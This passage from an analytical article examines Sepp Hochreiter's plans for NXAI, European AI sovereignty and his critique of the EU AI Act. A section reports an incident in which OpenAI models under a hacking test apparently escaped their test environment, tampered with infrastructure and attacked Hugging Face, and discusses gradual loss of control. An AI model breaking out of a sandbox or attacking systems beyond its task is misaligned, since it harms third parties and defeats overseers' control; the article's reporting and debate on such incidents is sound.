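He also claims first place in this field. In the abstract of a lecture that the Wilhelm Exner Medal Foundation's *The Laureate's Lecture 2025* (2025) announced in October 2025, he wrote that TiRex "set new standards" and beat Amazon, Salesforce, Google and Alibaba. That same month, however, *Xihe* (2025) reported that three versions of its forecaster, which is built on the transformer's attention mechanism, had beaten every model in its comparison on GIFT-Eval, a public collection of forecasting tests.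 TiRex-2's developers also used GIFT-Eval, but they compared their model only with publicly available ones. A factory owner would learn more from a trial on the factory's own data than from either ranking.

### Three phases of a technology

In the lecture abstract, Hochreiter also gives the theory behind the change of plan. He divides a technological revolution into basic research, scaling up and industrial application. Researchers try many methods in the first phase, nearly everyone uses the same one in the second, and a moderate variety returns in the third. In AI, the transformer dominated the scaling phase. Industry now needs models that are small, fast or good with sensor data, which gives other designs a chance. Hochreiter repeated the scheme in a talk in Erlangen on 17 August 2026. The abstract of that talk, reproduced in Andreas Maier's *Recording available* (2026), extends the third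 phase to machines and robots "that operate in the physical world".

Hochreiter's historical examples are the steam engine and the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser. His slide deck *Three Phases of Artificial Intelligence* assigns Newcomen's engine of 1712 to the scaling phase and James Watt's later engine to industrialisation. The steam engine suits his argument well because Watt's design used far less coal for the same work, and factories adopted it even though it came later.

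The example of ammonia supports his argument less well. He dates scaling up to Fritz Haber's work at the chemical company BASF in 1909 and industrialisation to Carl Bosch, who also worked for BASF, in 1910. If AI follows that example, the companies that built the largest models will also supply the factories. His scheme describes the past reasonably well, but an investor cannot use it to tell which of the two cases applies now.

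It does give smaller firms a reason to start. "Don't be afraid!" Hochreiter told entrepreneurs when he received the Wilhelm Exner Medal, according to the medal foundation's *Fear Not! AI Pioneer Sepp Hochreiter Awarded the Wilhelm Exner Medal* (2025). He described AI as a tool "like a hammer or a coffee machine" that people have to learn to use. The lecture abstract lists uses such as predicting machine failures, planning deliveries and checking quality. This is sensible advice for firms with years of sensor data and no AI department, which are also potential customers for NXAI.

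### Robots with a memory

NXAI's best-known partner is NEURA Robotics, from Metzingen in southern Germany. According to Industriemagazin, the two companies are developing a robot memory with two parts. Working memory covers the current situation, such as where the robot has just put down a screwdriver. Episodic memory stores past experience, so the robot can recognise a familiar situation and adapt its behaviour. A recurrent network is a natural candidate for working memory because it updates a compact summary with every new reading, but episodic memory is harder to fit into a fixed size.

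It is unclear how much NEURA needs NXAI. Three weeks before announcing the partnership, NEURA presented its own robot model, which combines vision, touch, sound and language "together with memory", according to *NEURA Robotics Introduces Neuron AI* (2026).

There are good reasons to try this in Europe. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in Berlin that no region had devoted itself so much to building first-class mechanical and electronic systems, as trend's *Nvidia investiert 10 Milliarden in Europa* (2026) reported. The skills and data from that work, in his view, are an excellent basis for AI in machines. Robots also lack the equivalent of the internet's texts to learn from, so whoever has the factories has the data. (Huang sells the chips for all this and holds a stake in NEURA.)

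But NEURA is only a partial example of European independence, because it relies on American investors and technology. In June 2026 it closed a funding round of up to 1.4 billion dollars, the largest ever in Germany. GTAI's *Robotics Company Sets New German VC Financing Record* (2026) lists Qualcomm, Nvidia and Amazon among the main investors, alongside Bosch and the European Investment Bank. NEURA trains its robots with Nvidia's processors and robotics software, and a partnership announced in Amazon's *NEURA Robotics and AWS Enter Strategic Collaboration to Accelerate Physical AI* (2026) adds Amazon's cloud. AgriTechTomorrow's *NEURA Robotics and NVIDIA Collaborate to Advance the Future of Physical AI* (2025) nevertheless quotes NEURA's founder, David Reger, on building "the sovereign infrastructure Europe needs" with partners like Nvidia. NXAI's memory would be a European part in a robot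 whose training depends on American suppliers.

### Scaling has not ended

The weak point in Hochreiter's timetable is that the second phase is still going on, as American spending on data centres shows. His own group's scaling study shows no sign of a natural end either. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues found that the error of both designs fell along a steady curve as the computing budget grew, even for small models trained on far more text than the usual recipe prescribes. They stopped at seven billion parameters, so the curve may flatten for much larger models. But as long as it holds, anyone who can pay for more computing power gets a better general model, and small industrial models have to compete with it.

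Other Europeans are still pursuing general models. Besides Mistral, the EU-funded consortium OpenEuroLLM is developing open language models for Europe's languages, the German project Soofi is working on an open model, and Ablatic AI, a spin-off in Linz itself, is pursuing a general European model. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the inventors of the transformer, wants to build a European AI with his own team. He puts the cost at 50 billion euros, partly for data centres that are available quickly, according to *KI-Pionier Uszkoreit will europäische KI bauen* (2026). This is 500 times the 100 million euros that NXAI had hoped to raise by early 2025. If Uszkoreit's estimate is even roughly right, NXAI was wise to stop pursuing a general model, but Europe will have to do without one of its own unless someone else builds it.

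The main question for Hochreiter's plan is whether Europe can do without a general model of its own. A company that runs a forecasting model on its own machines is as safe from a foreign supplier as one that runs Mistral's open model, and its production data stay on site. For a pump or a power grid, this may be enough sovereignty. Robots are different because, as Hochreiter told trend (2026), AI agents will soon steer them as well. An agent that can follow a spoken instruction and plan the work needs a general model. If that model is American or Chinese, a European memory module does not stop the model's owner from raising the price or withdrawing it. An open model such as Mistral's would reduce this risk, provided it is good enough for the job.

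The plan does even less to protect the culture he fears Europe will lose, because small industrial models have the advantage of not needing cultural knowledge, such as the works of Goethe.

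## His criticism of the EU AI Act and his view of when to regulate

Hochreiter's criticism of the EU AI Act depends heavily on the difference between AI built for one task and a general-purpose chatbot. Engineers can test a forecasting model for a pump on the job it will do, but nobody can list everything people will ask a chatbot. In 2023 he called the draft act too weak because it required no proper tests. In 2026 he advised politicians to regulate only once people are familiar with AI.

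### What counts as a test

In 2023, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms criticized the version of the Act that the European Parliament had just adopted. They wrote in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* that it demanded extensive documentation but set no testable level of quality. They called certifying AI on this basis "at best naive and at worst grossly negligent". They said they feared for the safety, health and rights of European citizens, so they wanted the law to be stricter on testable quality.

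They base their argument on how machine learning works. A programmer writes ordinary software rule by rule and can sometimes prove it correct. A neural network is produced by automatically adjusting millions of numbers, and it may handle three or four inputs well and fail on a similar one. The paper compares it to a vegetable knife that performs well in trials but cannot cut one variety of apple. Only measurement can show how often such failures happen. The paper calls quality measured this way functional trustworthiness.

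The developer first defines the domain of use so precisely that an outsider could draw random cases from it. For a system that reads X-rays, the developer specifies the machine, how patients must stand or lie, and which groups of people the system will examine. A risk analysis then sets the minimum performance, such as how many tumours the system may miss. Finally, testers draw fresh random cases from the domain and check whether the system meets that minimum.

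Suppose the risk analysis allows fewer than one failure in 1,000 cases. A system that fails exactly that often has a chance of 0.999ⁿ of getting through *n* random tests without a failure. For 95 per cent confidence, this chance must fall to 5 per cent:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The testers therefore need about 3,000 cases without a failure. If they find one failure, they need about 4,700 cases in all. If a doctor takes ten minutes to check each answer, 3,000 cases take 500 hours. Even a system that fails ten times less often than required has a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tests. Nessler and colleagues accept that many applications inevitably require a large effort.

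The cases also have to be new each time. If a certifier reuses a fixed set, information about it leaks into training, and the result no longer predicts the system's real-world performance. An update can make a system worse, so in principle each new version needs a new test. A company that updates its system every month would need 36,000 cases a year.

One author, Thomas Doms, had a commercial interest in compulsory testing. He works for TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company that had developed an AI certificate with Hochreiter's university and Nessler's employer, the Software Competence Center Hagenberg. The paper presents it as the only certificate on the market that covers the quality of the finished product. In 2023 the partners' work also led to TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture in Linz that sells such audits and would gain customers if a law required these tests.

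The method itself is standard statistics, however, and the auditors have found the faults it is meant to catch. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper that Hochreiter co-wrote, lists test data that had leaked into training, poorly defined domains and a lack of checks for changing conditions after launch.

The final law partly addresses the criticism. Article 9 requires developers of high-risk systems to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but it leaves the choice of thresholds to the developer and does not mention random sampling. Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing details. In September 2025, Schweighofer and colleagues wrote that there was still no detailed procedure for checking whether a system complies.

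### Training data and forbidden answers

The paper criticizes the rules for training data most sharply. The draft required "representative" data, partly to prevent discrimination. Nessler and colleagues call it a fallacy that such data guarantee a fair system, because training doesn't give every example equal influence. They argue that developers should be free to select, repeat or invent examples as long as the finished system passes its tests, and they call any direct restriction on this freedom "at best futile".

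They are right that representative data guarantee nothing, but a rule can still reduce risk, and random tests can also miss failures that affect small groups. If a minority makes up 1 per cent of patients, 3,000 random cases contain about 30 of its members. Even if the system passes all 30 tests, it could still fail for up to about 10 per cent of that minority. The paper allows testers to deliberately draw more cases from the minority, but someone has to think of that group first.

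The argument is also hard to reconcile with Hochreiter's later worry about culture. In 2026 he regretted that nobody can tell American companies which training data to use, but three years earlier he had argued that such rules are futile. An agency could resolve this conflict with his own method by defining a domain, such as Austrian history and literature, setting a minimum score and testing each chatbot on fresh random questions. It could then measure how much European knowledge a model had lost without controlling its training data.

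The paper concedes that the method is difficult to apply to chatbots. Testers can sample typical first questions, but a user who wants a forbidden answer will rephrase the question until the chatbot gives it, and random tests do not predict how well a system resists this. The paper therefore proposes a narrow legal duty for chatbots not to produce unethical content that the user did not ask for.

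They oppose legal limits that go further. They say restricted systems become less creative, even on unrelated topics, though they cite no study for this. Their main objection is that a law keeping certain ideas out of every assistant would be a very efficient form of censorship, because it would affect opinions while people are still forming them. If everybody wrote political texts with such assistants, people could hardly argue for changing the limits.

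If a few companies supply nearly all the assistants, their private rules can pose the same danger, yet the paper praises OpenAI's voluntary restrictions. The Act has not gone far in the direction the authors feared. Its clearest limit on content is a ban on AI tools that make fake nude pictures of real people or child sexual abuse material, which hardly restricts how people form opinions.

Hochreiter and his co-authors also doubted that compulsory watermarks would stop fake news, since malicious users can remove them. They preferred to have cameras and websites attach cryptographic signatures to genuine material, and suggested that only signed messages should be able to spread widely. Signatures would help readers trace a picture to its source, but restricting unsigned messages would limit the reach of people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

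### The sine function and the number 10²³

Hochreiter returned to the Act in the interview with Judex in August 2026. He said he had exchanged many emails with members of the European Parliament when the law was very young, and that they "had no idea" what AI was or could do. He thinks much of what he found inadequate then is still in the text. He criticized its definition of AI, which he paraphrased as anything that turns an input into an output through complex calculations. "The sine function does that too," he said, though he added that AI is very hard to define.

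The Act's definition is narrower. Article 3(1) covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A sine function does not meet this definition because mathematicians fixed the formula in advance, and the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, would have been a better example because the computer works out the slope from the data, although the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude some uses of this method from the definition.

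So his example fails, but his complaint is well supported. Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna, called the definition completely unclear at a briefing by the Science Media Center, a German press service for science, and said that the Commission's guidelines had made things worse. (She is not wholly independent of Schweighofer and colleagues, who count a 2024 paper she led among their own publications.) Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI in Deggendorf, said at the same briefing that computer scientists would never have come up with such a definition. He had helped write a legal commentary that takes 20 to 30 pages to explain those few lines.

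The definition's practical effect depends on the obligations attached to it. Ruth Janal, a law professor in Bayreuth, defends the Act's approach in Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI in Europe*. She points out that a system counts as high-risk mainly because of where people use it, such as in education, hiring, credit scoring or border control, regardless of the technology inside, and that the Commission can add new fields. On this reading, calling a pocket calculator AI would place little burden on its maker, because calculators aren't used to make decisions in these fields. But a firm that sorts job applications with a simple formula needs to know whether the Act applies to it.

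General-purpose models are the exception, because the amount of computation used to train them does matter. Hochreiter complained that the legislators had defined such a model as "something" trained with 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP). The Act describes it as a model with "significant generality" that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and does not mention 10²³ FLOP. That figure comes from Commission guidelines of July 2025, which use it as a rough indicator for models that generate language, or images or video from text. A model above the threshold that does only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, does not count as general-purpose.

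The law itself sets a threshold a hundred times higher, at 10²⁵ FLOP. Models above it are presumed to pose a systemic risk, and their developers must look for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

NXAI's own language model, xLSTM 7B, shows how arbitrary the lower line can be. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections. With 7 billion parameters and about 2.3 trillion tokens, the total is:

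6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²² FLOP

This is 3 per cent below the threshold of 10²³, but the estimate is too rough to rule out a true figure above it. Training on another 100 billion tokens, about 4 per cent more text, would have raised the estimate above the threshold without making the model noticeably more capable. NXAI cannot have aimed to stay below the threshold, since it released the model seven months before the guidelines appeared.

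Hochreiter is therefore right that the amount of computation used in training is a crude measure of what a model can do, and it becomes cruder as developers learn to build more capable models with less of it. But a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas lawyers can argue about "significant generality" for years. The developer of a model just above the threshold also has fairly modest duties, mainly documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. TiRex, NXAI's forecasting model, would not trigger these duties at any size because it forecasts measurements.

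### Which duties apply now

The Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, but its duties begin in stages. Bergt's *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported that further parts would apply from early August 2026, while the EU had postponed important rules. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems.

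| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| First bans, for example on social scoring | February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated images | August 2026 |
| Ban on "nudification" apps | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in products already under EU safety law | August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

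While the delay was still a proposal, Wendehorst said that lobbying by large companies had played a part, but that the main reason was that the standards were not ready, which left industry in an unreasonable position. The postponed part includes the duty to test against thresholds, which is the closest the Act comes to what Hochreiter wanted in 2023.

Corina Apachiţe of the car supplier AUMOVIO told Plattform Lernende Systeme that the Act's documentation duties come on top of existing ones and could make products more expensive and slower to develop, but that early compliance could also win customers' trust. Glauner knows of firms that drop AI altogether for fear that something about it might be illegal. He tells them to go ahead because he considers the list of bans manageable.

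Harsh critics of the law do not always see it as the main obstacle. In *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* (Constantin, 2026), the former British deputy prime minister and Meta executive called the law a "dog's dinner" built before ChatGPT. But he attributed Europe's problem to a lack of capital and a fragmented market, and Hochreiter's own difficulties in raising money support that explanation.

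### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hochreiter advises politicians to reduce people's fear of AI. He expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys, though he gave Judex no figures. He dismisses the fear of extinction because an AI "has no will of its own" and does only what people have taught it.

Judex then asked him about an incident from July 2026. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), published in TIME, reported that OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software, but the models instead broke into the systems that ran the test, got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hochreiter called this "purely a PR stunt". He said that nothing had escaped by itself, because an AI needs an instruction, and that somebody must have left open a route to the internet that a sealed test environment should not have.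 If the AI was told to look for every possible way to reach a result, he said, a computer would carry out whatever the model suggested.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, supported part of this explanation. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had found a way to cheat but had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." There were also early doubts about how OpenAI had presented the affair, and *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported calls for more transparency.

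The charge of a publicity stunt is much weaker. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models had attacked it, so there was a real victim. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the day after the interview, with a technical report and a link to an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator. It covers misaligned behaviour in training and testing, tampering with infrastructure and gaps in OpenAI's safeguards. Hochreiter could not have read it when he spoke. A company may gain attention by admitting such failures without having invented them.

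His own account also describes a safety problem, in which a loosely worded instruction and an open connection were enough for software to attack another company. He thinks an instruction that ruled out certain methods would have changed the result. That may be true, but someone would have to test whether the model obeys such a ban. The claim that AI does only what people teach it is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, which describes the outcome of training as unpredictable.

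The paper had treated systems that keep adapting and find solutions to new problems as a separate type of AI, because no test could establish in advance how they would behave. It said that the stories of human extinction applied only to this type, and that nobody seriously considered releasing it. The agents of 2026 fit that description at least in part, since they look for their own way to a goal.

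Thilo Hagendorff, who leads a research group on AI safety in Stuttgart, considers the break-in "no outlier". In *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* (Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues, 2026), he agrees with Hochreiter that a sudden takeover by AI is unlikely. He expects a chain of small incidents in which people give up a little more control each time. He also says that Germany has no professorship devoted to AI safety in the narrow sense and so trains hardly anyone who could check models independently.

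### First familiarity, then rules

Hochreiter says AI needs laws and standards, "but only once people use AI" and are familiar with it. He compares AI to the car, which would cause a great many accidents without rules. He argues that frightened people never learn how to handle the technology. The car comparison can also support earlier regulation, because many people died on the roads before seat belts and crash tests became compulsory.

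Kersting, the Darmstadt professor who is more optimistic about Europe, told Lüber that it would be negligent not to regulate AI sensibly, but also warned against overregulation. He expects demand for well-regulated and therefore reliable systems to grow. Janal adds that the Act spares companies a patchwork of national laws and applies equally to American and Chinese developers who sell in Europe. She concedes that international technology companies have often ignored European rules, which makes enforcement important. Winter (2026) reported in *AI-Revolution* that participants at an event in Bonn in November 2026 discussed computing infrastructure and clear rules together as conditions for Europe's future in AI.

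Others want regulation sooner. In October 2026 about 300 experts from 27 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for independent checks of new models and a duty to report when AI gets out of control. According to News.at's *Forscher fordern strengere Regulierung von KI-Modellen* (2026), they consider voluntary promises insufficient and also want test environments to be physically cut off from the internet by default. Cutting them off would close the gap that Hochreiter blamed for the break-in, and would place no burden on an office worker or a factory just starting to use AI.

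Hochreiter's 2023 and 2026 positions are difficult to reconcile as they stand. His 2023 paper called for mandatory statistical tests as part of approval, before a product reaches the market. In 2026 he advised waiting to regulate until people are familiar with a product, which requires letting it onto the market first. The two positions are consistent only if he wants strict tests now for systems with a defined job, such as reading X-rays, but would wait to regulate general assistants. That distinction would be sensible and would suit the limits of his method, but he did not make it in the interview.

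The paper also treats rules as a way to create trust, since standards and certificates are part of why people rely on technology. If that is right, tests would help reduce the fear that Hochreiter wants to overcome, and there is little reason to delay them. He also doesn't say when people will be familiar enough with AI. Janal noted in September 2025 that AI was already used in many areas of everyday life. Under the postponed timetable, until December 2027 a company can sell software that ranks job applicants without the Act requiring any of the tests Hochreiter called for.
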